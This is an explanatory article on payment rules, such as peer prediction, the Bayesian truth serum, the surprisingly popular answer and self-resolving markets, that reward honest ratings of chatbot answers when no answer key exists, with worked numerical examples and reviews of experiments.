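The simplest rule of this kind, output agreement, rewards two raters when their reports match. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are faulty, and each rater independently flags 80% of the faulty answers and, by mistake, 20% of the sound ones. Raters then flag 26% of all answers. Most of those flags are mistakes, because sound answers are so common, and a rater who thinks they have found a fault is right only 30.8% of the time. The probability that a peer will flag the same answer is

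0.308 × 0.8 + 0.692 × 0.2 = 0.38.

Flagging the answer would therefore match the peer's report 38% of the time, while approving it would match 62%, so a rater who wants the reward should approve it despite seeing the fault. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that output agreement encourages honest reports only if raters always think their peers most likely saw what they saw. That condition fails whenever faults are rare and hard to recognize.

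### Scoring the forecast behind a report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed treating each report as a forecast. The rater says only whether they saw a fault. The developer, who knows how common faults are and how often raters flag them, uses this report to calculate the chance that a peer will flag the same answer, which is 38.5% if the rater flagged it and 21.6% if the rater approved it. The developer then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the peer's actual report.

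With the logarithmic rule, a rater who has seen a fault and flags it expects

0.385 ln(0.385) + 0.615 ln(0.615) = −0.67.

If the same rater approves the answer, the developer scores them on the lower forecast, and they expect

0.385 ln(0.216) + 0.615 ln(0.784) = −0.74.

| What the rater saw | Average score for flagging | Average score for approving |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| No fault | −0.59 | −0.52 |

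In both rows, a rater earns more by being honest if the peer is honest too. Honest reporting is therefore a truthful equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The developer can add a fixed amount to every payment so that raters don't lose money on average, and can multiply the scores to make reading worth the effort.

The multiplier has to be large because a rater who approves everything without reading averages −0.578 against honest peers, only 0.019 less than one who reads. If reading takes 50 cents' worth of time, each point of score must be worth about $26 to make reading worthwhile, and the best and worst payments for a single answer then differ by $34.

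Raters can report one after another. Miller and colleagues show that the developer can score each rater against the next one and update the forecasts as reports come in. Later raters can then see the earlier reports, which could help when a live answer must be judged quickly.

### When few peers know about the fault

Honesty is guaranteed only if the rater and the developer make the same forecast of the peer's report. They need a common prior, and the rater must know nothing else that would help predict that report. Each of the two raters who know about warfarin violates the second condition, because each also knows that most people haven't heard of the danger.

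If only one of the other nine raters will flag the ibuprofen answer, a randomly chosen peer has an 11% chance of flagging it. The developer's forecast after an approval, 21.6%, is closer to 11% than the forecast after a flag, so the informed rater expects −0.54 from flagging and −0.39 from approving. With these numbers, flagging is the better choice for the rater only if they expect at least 30% of peers to flag the answer too. Peer prediction can protect a rater from being outvoted on a fault that a fair number of others will notice, but it discourages raters from reporting a fault that almost nobody else will notice.

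Miller and colleagues describe a similar difficulty on a review panel. An economist who knows some computer science may have an opinion about a proposal and also a good idea of what the computer scientists will think of it. If the panel asks only for the opinion, the economist may shift it toward what the others are likely to say. Miller and colleagues suggest asking separately for anything else that would help predict the other reports. The Bayesian truth serum does something similar by asking every rater to predict how the raters will vote.

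### An equilibrium in which nobody reads

Even when everyone shares the developer's estimates, raters can earn less if they all report honestly than if they all approve every answer. In the example, honest reporting by everyone averages −0.56. If everyone approves, each report implies a 78.4% chance that the peer will approve, and the peer always does, so each rater earns ln(0.784), or −0.24. A rater who flags an answer while everyone else approves earns −0.49.

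In an uninformative equilibrium, all raters give the same report regardless of what they saw, and nobody gains by doing otherwise. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) explains why peer prediction always has such equilibria. If nobody else's report depends on what they saw, a rater has no reason to base their own report on what they saw.

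Miller and colleagues recognized the danger of collusion and suggested choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in. They also noted that if raters fund one another's payments, so that the total is fixed, collusion can't make all of them better off. But a developer who wants to pay people for reading has to add outside money.

### How people played the game

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people find these equilibria. Nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played a game about Halloween. In each round, the computer chose one of two kinds of house with equal probability. One kind gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. Each player privately received a candy from the chosen house and told a clown which candy it was. The clown couldn't check, and the instructions made clear that players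 could claim either candy.

Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each received $1 plus their average reward per round, which depended on how their claims compared with the others'. All four payment rules had a truthful equilibrium.

| Reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Most common uninformative ending | Games ending in honest play |
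|---|---|---|---|
| $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | All claim M&M's: 46% | 5% or fewer |
| $0.98 | $1.50 | All claim gummy bears: 36% | Under 4% |
| $0.90 | $0.80 | Random claims: 11% | None |
| $0.50 | $0.15 | All claim M&M's: under 2% | None |

In the second version, both kinds of uniform claim paid the same, which should have made it harder to settle on one. Many groups still settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy, and players said in the exit survey that they had done so deliberately. The last two versions made uniform claims unattractive, which stopped most groups from coordinating on them but didn't make the groups honest. In the third version, more than half of the players made claims nearly at random, perhaps because the payment table was hard to understand.

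Another set of players received a flat 90 cents per round and played alone. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with 15 to 20% of players under the three peer prediction rules with reported figures. The peer prediction payments seem to have prompted people to look for a strategy who would otherwise have just reported their candy.

The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that people will choose the honest equilibrium. But its players were in small fixed groups and saw each other's past claims, so they could coordinate more easily than strangers rating different answers. Looking at a candy also takes no effort, whereas a rater on flat pay can save time by not reading the answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge both limits and propose shuffling the groups between rounds.

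Other trials of peer prediction have had more favorable results. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared it with prediction markets on an online opinion-poll platform and found that the two performed similarly, though peer prediction can also handle questions with no verifiable outcome. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown call the experimental record mixed and cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully. Two drew on the Bayesian truth serum, and the third, by Faltings and colleagues, tested incentives meant to counter bias in crowd work.

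### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

Raters who approve everything give matching reports even on unrelated answers. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced a way to avoid rewarding this kind of agreement. Each rater judges several answers. The developer pays a rater for agreeing with a peer on the same answer, then subtracts from that payment if the rater's report on that answer matches the peer's report on a different one.

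In the example, honest raters agree 68% of the time when they rate the same answer and 61.5% of the time when they rate different answers, so their average score is the difference, 0.065. Raters who approve everything agree 100% of the time in both cases and score zero, and raters who answer at random also average zero. A rater who has seen a fault expects 0.385 − 0.26, or about +0.12, from flagging it and −0.12 from approving the answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh wanted to pay for effort as well as honesty, because crowd workers form an opinion only when the job requires one. At $7.70 per point, a rater would earn an average of 50 cents for reading an answer and nothing for skipping it.

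Correlated agreement, developed by Shnayder and colleagues in 2016, extends the idea to more than two possible reports. Suppose the ratings are "sound", "minor fault" and "dangerous". If one rater chooses "minor fault" and another chooses "dangerous", they may have noticed the same problem. The method counts a pair of reports as agreement if it occurs more often when two raters judge the same answer than when they judge different answers. The developer has to know these frequencies or have enough data to estimate them.

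*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) needs very few answers. The developer splits the answers that two raters share into two batches and calculates a determinant for each:

(both flag × both approve) − (only the first flags × only the second flags).

The payment is the product of the two determinants. With probabilities in place of counts, each batch's determinant in the example is 0.10 × 0.58 − 0.16 × 0.16, or 0.032, for honest raters and zero for raters who approve everything. If one rater reads half of the answers and approves the rest, each determinant halves and the expected payment falls to a quarter of its original value. Any such habit shrinks the determinant or leaves its size unchanged, so honesty is a best strategy whatever the other rater does. With two possible reports, four shared answers are enough.

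These multi-task methods assume that the answers look alike before anyone reads them and that raters treat every answer the same way. They also don't help the two raters who know about warfarin. Flagging the ibuprofen answer would earn them 0.11 − 0.26, or −0.15, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

The scores are also noisy. With one comparison per answer, an honest rater averaging 0.065 would need about 360 answers for that average to be two standard errors above zero. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from the online course provider edX and found that scores varied less under correlated agreement than under the others.

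### Bonuses with a cut-off

Under all these methods, raters who want the highest average score do best by answering honestly. But employers often prefer to pay a bonus only to raters who score above a cut-off, and then a strategy with a lower average score can earn more.

The peer truth serum illustrates the problem. It pays for agreement in inverse proportion to how common the report is, so in the example a rater earns 1/0.26, or 3.85, for a matching flag and 1.35 for a matching approval. An honest rater averages 1.17, and one who flags everything averages 1.00. But the honest rater gets the top payment on only 10% of answers, while the one who flags everything gets it on 26%. If raters received a bonus only for the top payment, flagging everything would be the better strategy.

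Zhang, Pennock and colleagues looked for rules under which honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score, so that honesty remains the best choice however pay rises with the score. They found no existing mechanism that achieves this without strong assumptions. Miller and colleagues had suggested one remedy for cautious raters, which is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. But a single lottery adds so much randomness that, for output agreement over 100 answers, the score becomes ten times less sensitive to effort relative to its random variation.

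Their own proposal, enforced agreement, fixes the number of flags in advance. If the target is 26 flags in 100 answers and a rater flags only 10, the developer changes 16 randomly chosen approvals to flags and then pays for plain agreement, so approving everything no longer helps. In simulations with 50 raters and 500 tasks, this method with a cut-off bonus generally needed the smallest budget to produce a given level of effort. The simulations don't show how real people would respond. The guarantee covers only cases with two possible reports and assumes that the peer is honest, so it doesn't rule out coordination.

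### Cues that everyone can see

Raters can defeat the multi-task methods by all basing their reports on the same superficial feature. Suppose half of the answers are longer than 300 words, and raters flag exactly those. They always agree about the same answer and agree half the time about different ones, so each averages 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. That is nearly eight times what honest raters earn, and they can do it without reading the answers. If faults are unrelated to length, a rater who went back to honest reading while the others kept flagging by length would average zero.

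Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that no method can rule out raters relying on an easy cue, such as length, if it uses only their reports and no advance information about how those reports are related. Nobody can tell from the reports alone whether raters are agreeing about faults or about length. When careful reading takes effort and using the cue takes none, there are always situations in which every rater prefers the cue.

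Their remedy is to have a trusted person check some of the answers. Paying raters simply for agreeing with the checker wouldn't work in the example, because a rater who approves everything agrees with a perfect checker 90% of the time, while an honest rater agrees only 80% of the time. But the developer can again subtract agreement between ratings of different answers. Honest raters then average 0.108 points per checked answer, while raters who approve everything or go by length average zero. If the developer checks 5% of answers and pays a flat amount for the rest, each point must be worth about $93 to cover 50 cents of reading per answer.

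Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that using peer prediction on the unchecked answers increases the number of checks needed, for all the mechanisms they knew of that need no advance knowledge of the correlations. With flat pay, the checks only have to make reading worthwhile for each rater, but with peer payments they also have to outweigh what raters earn by agreeing on the cue. If a point from a peer is worth as much as a point from the checker, the developer in the example would have to check about 80% of answers before raters earned as much by all reporting honestly as by all flagging by length, even if reading took no effort.

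The proof accounts for the number of checks but not the cost of the rewards, so it applies better to course grades or points than to cash. An earlier study by the same group found that giving raters a constant reward except when their work was checked worked well over three years of student grading in a large class.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Asking a language model for the verdict is a particularly useful shortcut for raters because it can produce agreement on almost any task. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models on a text summarization task. Software that detects machine-written prose doesn't help when the rater only clicks a button.

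In this method, the developer has a language model judge each answer, then applies correlated agreement separately to the answers the model flagged and the ones it approved. Two raters who copied a similar model will agree mostly because of its verdicts, so much of their agreement disappears within each group. If two raters flag the same answers among those the model approved, they have probably noticed something the model missed.

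For full protection, the developer's copy of the verdict would have to account for all the agreement among the cheats. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-4, and found that it didn't. Even separate responses from the same model shared patterns that one more response couldn't account for. When the developer used the same model as the cheats, people generally still agreed with each other more than the model agreed with people or with itself. This weaker condition is enough to catch raters who copy or guess on some of their tasks, but not those who read an answer and then blend their view with the model's.

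The researchers then replaced some raters in existing datasets with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured how often a genuine rater scored higher than a cheat. In a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, the figure was 85% for the new method, compared with 70% for ordinary correlated agreement and 68% for Dawid and Skene's method. In the worst tenth of the trials, the figure was at most 77% for the new method and at most 45% for the others, below the 50% expected by chance. The improvement on toxic comments was much smaller, from 89% to 91%.

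The true figures could differ, because some of the supposedly genuine raters may have been cheating too. The models are also old, and Zhang, Pang and colleagues expected the gap between models and people to narrow. As it does, agreement between people will be harder to distinguish from agreement with a model. A rater who copies a current model may be more accurate than the eight who approve of ibuprofen, but the developer could get the same verdict directly from the model.

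### Questions with known answers

The main alternative to peer prediction is a bonus for raters who do well on golden questions, which are hidden test items with known answers. Unlike random audits, these questions let the developer choose how many faults to include. Suppose the developer uses 20 test items, half of them faulty, with a pass mark of 14. A rater who is right 80% of the time has a 91% chance of passing, and one who guesses has a 6% chance. A rater who approves everything gets 10 right and always fails. This test is far more informative than 20 peer prediction scores. At $30 per audit, it costs $600 to prepare, but the developer can use it for many raters until the answers leak.

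Raters can respond to test items by doing just enough work to pass. Liu and colleagues proved that this makes the gains from adding items slower than ordinary statistics would suggest. The developer's loss, compared with controlling the rater's effort directly, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of items. Going from 25 items to 100 would reduce it by a factor of about 2.4. They recommend between a few tens and a hundred items, since raters can more easily identify and share a small set.

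An experiment with 90 raters on the recruitment site Prolific compared realistic test items with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". For each type, it measured the difference in accuracy on the other questions between raters who got every test item right and those who missed at least one. The difference was larger with the realistic items, so they were better at identifying good raters. The experiment doesn't show how much a bonus improves raters' work.

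Liu and colleagues choose test items from the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons on which it was most certain. But a reward model trained by people who don't know about warfarin could be certain that the ibuprofen answer is better, and the test would penalize the two raters who know that it isn't. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the selected items, so a pharmacist could correct this one before any rater saw it.

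## The Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

Peer prediction can discourage the two raters who know about warfarin from flagging the ibuprofen answer, because it gives them no way to report that few others know of the danger. The Bayesian truth serum (BTS), a payment rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004, lets them report this by asking each person to answer a question and predict how everyone else will answer it. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

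### Two scores for each person

Let xₖ be the share of people who gave answer k, and let yₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, who use BTS as a training reward for a language model, write the payment as the sum of two scores. Someone who gives answer k receives an information score of

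ln(xₖ / yₖ).

They also receive a prediction score of

α × [x₁ ln(p₁/x₁) + x₂ ln(p₂/x₂) + …],

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares they predicted for each answer, and α sets how much predictions count.

Suppose a large panel judges the chatbot's advice about the sore knee. Everyone predicts that 15% will call it misleading and 85% will call it fine, but the actual shares are 30% and 70%. "Misleading" earns an information score of ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and "fine" earns ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. A payment for siding with the majority would have rewarded "fine" instead.

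When α is 1, the panel's prediction of 15% lowers each person's score by 0.07. A prediction of 30% would have scored zero, the best possible prediction score. The total is 0.62 for each person who answered "misleading" and −0.27 for each person who answered "fine". The whole panel's scores add up to zero, as they always do when α is 1.

### Why an honest answer should pay

In the peer prediction example, a rater who has seen a fault expects 38% of the others to flag the answer. But most of the others will have seen no fault and will predict only 22%, so the rater expects the average prediction to be about 28%. The rater therefore expects flags to be more common than predicted and approvals to be less common.

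In a large panel of honest people, flagging earns this rater an average information score of 0.13, while approving earns −0.31. A rater who saw no fault expects −0.17 from flagging and 0.04 from approving, so both raters do best by being honest. Unlike Miller and colleagues' method, BTS doesn't require the developer to know the underlying rates, because the predictions supply that information.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment rules of this kind and notes that BTS was meant to recreate the incentives of the logarithmic scoring rule. In the example, an honest rater who flags a faulty answer scores 2.43 more in total than an honest rater who approves it. The logarithmic rule would produce exactly the same gap if the developer had an answer key and scored the two raters on their real estimates of the chance of a fault (30.8%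 and 2.7%, respectively).

### What the argument assumes

BTS requires raters to share a common prior, so that their predictions differ only because of what they noticed in this answer. For example, a rater who has seen a fault might think the other raters are careless, and expect only 5% of them to flag the answer but their average prediction to be about 22%. The rater would then expect flags to be less common than predicted, and so expect a higher score for approving the answer. Lehmann notes that the answers and predictions collected for BTS would reveal whether people share a prior, but found no study that reports checking this. Data from related forecasting studies often show very different priors.

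Noticing a fault must also change how a rater expects others to answer. If every rater predicted that 26% would flag the output, whatever they had seen themselves, they would not expect either answer to be more common than predicted, and nobody would gain by being honest.

The panel has to be large because each rater's answer is scored against the group's average prediction, which includes the rater's own. Suppose a rater in a group of ten flags an answer and expects 30% of the group to do so. With α at 1, the rater scores best by predicting 22%, because the lower figure makes flags look more surprising. In a group of 1,000, the best prediction is 29.9%. Small groups also make the comparison coarse, since ten people can't produce a share of one in 16.

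Finally, each rater must expect the others to be honest. BTS also has equilibria in which answers are uninformative, and because the scores add up to zero, the panel's total score is no higher when everyone is honest.

### Smaller panels and simpler bets

Witkowski and Parkes's robust BTS (2012) works with three raters instead of a large panel, but only for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the second rater predicts that 20% of people will flag an answer. The developer raises that figure to 40% if the first rater flags the answer and lowers it to zero if the first rater approves it. The developer then scores the altered forecast against the third rater's report, using the quadratic rule. A rater who has seen a fault will think the second rater's forecast is too low and will want to raise it. The first rater's own prediction earns a separate score. Later variants by Radanovic and Faltings allow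 more than two answers, and some do without the common prior.

Bayesian markets, which Baillon introduced in 2017, replace the numerical prediction with a single bet. Each rater buys or sells an asset whose value is the share of raters who buy it. Suppose buying means calling the chatbot's answer faulty, and the developer sets a price of 30 cents. If everyone is honest, a rater who has seen a fault expects the asset to be worth 38 cents and buys it, while a rater who has seen none expects it to be worth 22 cents and sells.

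This is easier to explain than a logarithm, but the developer has to choose a price between the two expectations. At 45 cents, for example, everyone would sell. Bayesian markets also work only for yes-or-no questions, and the developer covers the traders' winnings because every trade is with them.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

BTS determines what to pay each person, but not which answer a developer should act on. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed using the same two questions to choose an answer. Their method selects the surprisingly popular answer, the one whose actual share of votes most exceeds its predicted share, and doesn't require anyone's pay to depend on the result.

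One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because they knew it as a large and historic city. Those who said no probably also knew that the capital is Harrisburg. The yes voters expected nearly everyone to agree with them, and the no voters expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore got more votes than people predicted, which made it the surprisingly popular answer.

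Weighting votes by confidence doesn't reliably solve this problem. Prelec and colleagues proved this by constructing two idealized questions that have the same votes and confidence but different correct answers.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
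| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

Only the predictions distinguish the two cases. In the model behind the table, each voter knows what share of people would vote yes if the answer were yes, and what share would if it were no. Voters don't know which answer is true, so they predict a share between the two. If the panel is large, the actual share of yes votes is therefore above every prediction when the answer is yes and below every prediction when it is no.

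In the ibuprofen example, the method works if the eight raters who approve the answer predict 5% objections and the two informed raters predict 20%. The average prediction is then 8%, and the actual share is 20%, so the method selects the objection. But if the eight have learned that a quarter of raters object to almost anything, they predict 25%. The average prediction rises to 24%, which is above the actual share, so the dangerous answer passes.

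Small panels also produce false alarms. Suppose one answer in ten is dangerous, and each rater objects to 20% of dangerous answers and 5% of sound ones. An ideal rater who approved an answer would predict that 6.3% of raters object, and one who objected would predict 9.6%. In a panel of ten, a single objection is 10%, which exceeds the average prediction, so the method would reject 40% of sound answers. With 100 raters it would reject 23%, and with 1,000 fewer than 2%. The earlier quorum rule does better with only 101 raters, but the developer has to know the objection rates to set it.

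### How often it beats a vote

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which they also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence.

The method cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The general knowledge participants, who came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, predicted a vote between 40% and 60% on 81% of the items, compared with 22% in the other studies. Predictions this close to an even split rarely overturn a majority.

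Art prices are a better parallel to rare faults in chatbot answers. People know that most artworks are cheap, so they tend to guess low when they don't know a piece. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, while the majority vote of professionals was correct only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

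Later results have been less impressive. Lehmann reports that Wilkening and colleagues (2022) replicated the original findings, but in their own study the method was not significantly better than majority voting or confidence weighting. A related method they tested, which compares people's own probabilities with the probabilities they expect from others, did significantly better. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) found little advantage over simpler methods in three studies, though their participants were barely better than chance, which left little knowledge to recover. Methods that adjust averages using people's predictions of others' answers have had similar trouble outside the laboratory. One by Palley and Soll (2019) reduced error by only about 1% on college basketball games.

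A developer would probably gain most by asking the second question only for answers where specialist knowledge matters. The majority is usually right about ordinary answers without it, and asking every rater for a prediction takes extra time.

### Whether people become more honest

In one group of experiments, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and terms they recognized from a list that included invented ones. Participants who were told that honesty would maximize their pay claimed to recognize fewer items and were better at rejecting the invented ones. Some participants also earned a small sum for every item they claimed to know. This bonus led people on otherwise flat pay to exaggerate, but the exaggeration almost disappeared among those promised a reward for honesty.

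Weaver and Prelec also asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. Those who had to donate gave 44%, while those answering hypothetically said 77%. A third group, who also answered hypothetically but were told that answering honestly would earn them money, said 47%.

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues found more honest reporting in much larger surveys. According to Lehmann, participants reported coin tosses and dice rolls, and were paid more for reporting heads and high numbers. The researchers couldn't check any single report, but they knew what distribution honest reports should have. Participants exaggerated less after reading that an algorithm developed at MIT could detect truth-telling and that the top third of scorers would get a 50-cent bonus.

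John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed psychologists about questionable research practices. They linked to Prelec's paper, told one group that BTS rewards truthful answers, and made the resulting payments to charity. Slightly more people in this group admitted to the practices. But the proof that BTS rewards truthful answers assumes that no respondents lie, while the survey assumed that some do, because it also asked how many offenders would deny their conduct.

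Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) studied a task closer to rating chatbot answers, in which laypeople judged the quality of content under several payment schemes. Participants who were told that honest answers would earn more money were more accurate than those paid under a proper scoring rule.

Other trials found smaller effects. In Barrage and Lee's study (2010), 40% of students voted for a donation when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. Telling students that BTS rewarded honesty lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and warning them about the tendency to overstate generosity worked equally well. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found that BTS did not change answers about health, well-being and language knowledge, except that participants were slightly less likely to accept a preselected answer.

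### The payment or the promise

Nearly all these studies told participants that honesty would pay best without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. It would work equally well if the researchers never calculated a score, so the results mostly show what happens when people believe the claim. The claim is also true only if the assumptions hold and everyone else is honest. Many of the studies paid bonuses only to the top scorers, which can change the best strategy even when those conditions are met.

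In one of their experiments, Weaver and Prelec left out the claim and showed participants their BTS scores after each question. Participants said they recognized fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the scores. In Frank and colleagues' experiment, however, adding a running score to the promise made little further difference.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) provide better evidence about payments. They tested peer betting, an extension of the Bayesian market, and explained the rewards fully without suggesting that honesty was the best strategy. Participants had to work out which of two boxes the researchers had chosen. They could draw a marble from the chosen box as a clue, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. Those who bet on the correct answer did the most extra tasks, followed by those who bet on their peers' answers, then those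 on flat pay. Extra effort made the judgments more accurate.

In a second study, peer betting increased admissions of breaking infection-control guidance by 10%, though participants said they understood the task less well. A separate trial of a Bayesian market found no effect on honesty. So there is some reason to think paying raters by comparing their reports can make them work harder, but no direct evidence that the full BTS formula would do so over months of rating. Raters who saw thousands of scores would also have many chances to discover that the promise about honesty wasn't always true.

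### Markets settled by their own last forecast

The Bayesian truth serum compares reports that people make separately. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that shows each rater the earlier forecasts and uses the final forecast in place of a verdict. Raters arrive one at a time and state a probability, and after each forecast the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last few raters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money for moving the forecast closer to the final one.

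If the final probability is r, a rater who moved the forecast from q to q′ earns

r ln(q′/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)),

multiplied by whatever sum the developer chooses. Suppose that sum is $1 and a rater raises the probability of a fault from 30% to 60%. The rater gains 44 cents if the market closes at 80% and loses 31 cents if it closes at 20%.

A rater paid for matching the last forecast has a reason to mislead the person who makes it. Exaggerating may make that person more certain, and confident agreement pays more than hesitant agreement. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by ensuring that enough people with independent information come later, so a single false report has little influence on the outcome. They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium. If everyone repeats the same forecast, they all earn nothing because nobody has improved on the previous one.

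The number of later raters needed depends on how well each one can tell faulty answers from sound ones. If raters flag 80% of faulty answers and 20% of sound ones, the formula in the proof requires six later raters. If they flag only 20% of dangerous answers and 5% of sound ones, it requires 250. Fewer might work in practice, because the formula gives a number that is guaranteed to be enough, which may not be the smallest. But the market is least practical for faults that few people notice, such as the one in the ibuprofen answer.

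The market is also slow. To average 20 paid forecasts and six flat fees, the developer would close the market with probability 1/26 after each forecast. If each rater took 75 seconds to read the answer, the market would last about half an hour on average. That delay might be acceptable in training, but a patient would have read the advice long before the market closed.

The proof assumes that raters share a common prior and that their observations are independent once the truth is fixed. Later raters must also be able to infer from earlier forecasts what the earlier raters saw. A pharmacist who raises the probability to 95% could lose money if the next ten people don't understand why and lower it again. Letting raters attach a reason to each forecast might help, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

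Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments with people, and the existing trials used simpler designs. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) had participants trade play money on the share of black balls in an urn. Markets that closed at random and paid out at the closing price were as accurate as ordinary markets. But many participants failed the comprehension check, so they may have traded as if the market were ordinary. Slamka and colleagues (2012) compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market among 78 people. The self-resolving designs were slightly less accurate, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

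### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) avoids the wait for a last trader by dividing forecasters into separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other team to research a question carefully have an incentive to do the same.

Both teams could also settle on an easy answer. In one of the paper's examples, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all agree, so they could all say zero without doing any work. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster known to do careful work can remove this equilibrium, because the others then have to match that person's answer. The result assumes that everyone who does the work expects to reach the same conclusion.

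In a test of the incentive, 1,284 people recruited through Prolific forecast ten outcomes for the end of June 2021, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on actual outcomes. A second competed to predict the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third was told that its forecasts would not be scored. The error measure compares each person with the unscored group's average, and lower figures are better.

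| Group | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, full range of forecasts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored on superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

For central forecasts, predicting the superforecasters' answers worked about as well as predicting the outcomes, but it worked slightly less well when estimates of how high or low each outcome might be were included. Both scored groups did significantly better than the unscored group.

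Lehmann points out that the participants knew they were predicting experts, and that the experts were competing to forecast the actual outcomes, so the experiment didn't test two ordinary groups predicting each other. This makes the result stronger evidence for paying raters to predict a pharmacist's verdict than for letting two lay panels settle each other's bets. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody could observe the true effects, so the agreement doesn't establish accuracy.

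In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose using reciprocal scoring to judge how insightful explanations are, which is closer to judging a chatbot's answer. Rare knowledge remains a problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article gains by ignoring it if the other team won't find it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But the payment depends on the team's median, so whoever finds the article must persuade about half of their teammates before it affects anyone's score.

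## Truth-telling mechanisms with language models in place of the crowd

Several research teams have tried peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum with language models in place of human raters. Researchers can tell a model to lie, hide the answer key from the mechanism, and then use the key to check whether honest answers scored higher. These experiments test the mechanisms rather than human judgment, so they can't show how people would respond to the same incentives.

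### Scoring an answer by what it helps predict

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted peer prediction to written answers. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely each participant was to write what it wrote. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it never has to judge whether an answer is right.

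To score one participant, the expert first estimates the probability of a second participant's answer from the question alone. It then reads the first participant's answer and estimates the same probability again. The first participant's score is

ln P(second answer, given the first) − ln P(second answer).

Suppose the expert initially assigns a 20% probability to the second model warning the patient with the sore knee against ibuprofen, and the second model does give that warning. If the first model's answer explained the interaction with warfarin and raised the probability to 50%, the first model scores ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If the answer recommended ibuprofen and lowered the probability to 10%, the first model scores −0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert. The probabilities cover the whole text, including the reasoning, which was typically 300 to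 1,000 words long.

The idea is that a well-informed participant can work out what a less informed one will say, but not the reverse. In slides on the same work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of three, the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that others will say three, but someone who says three is unlikely to expect others to say four.

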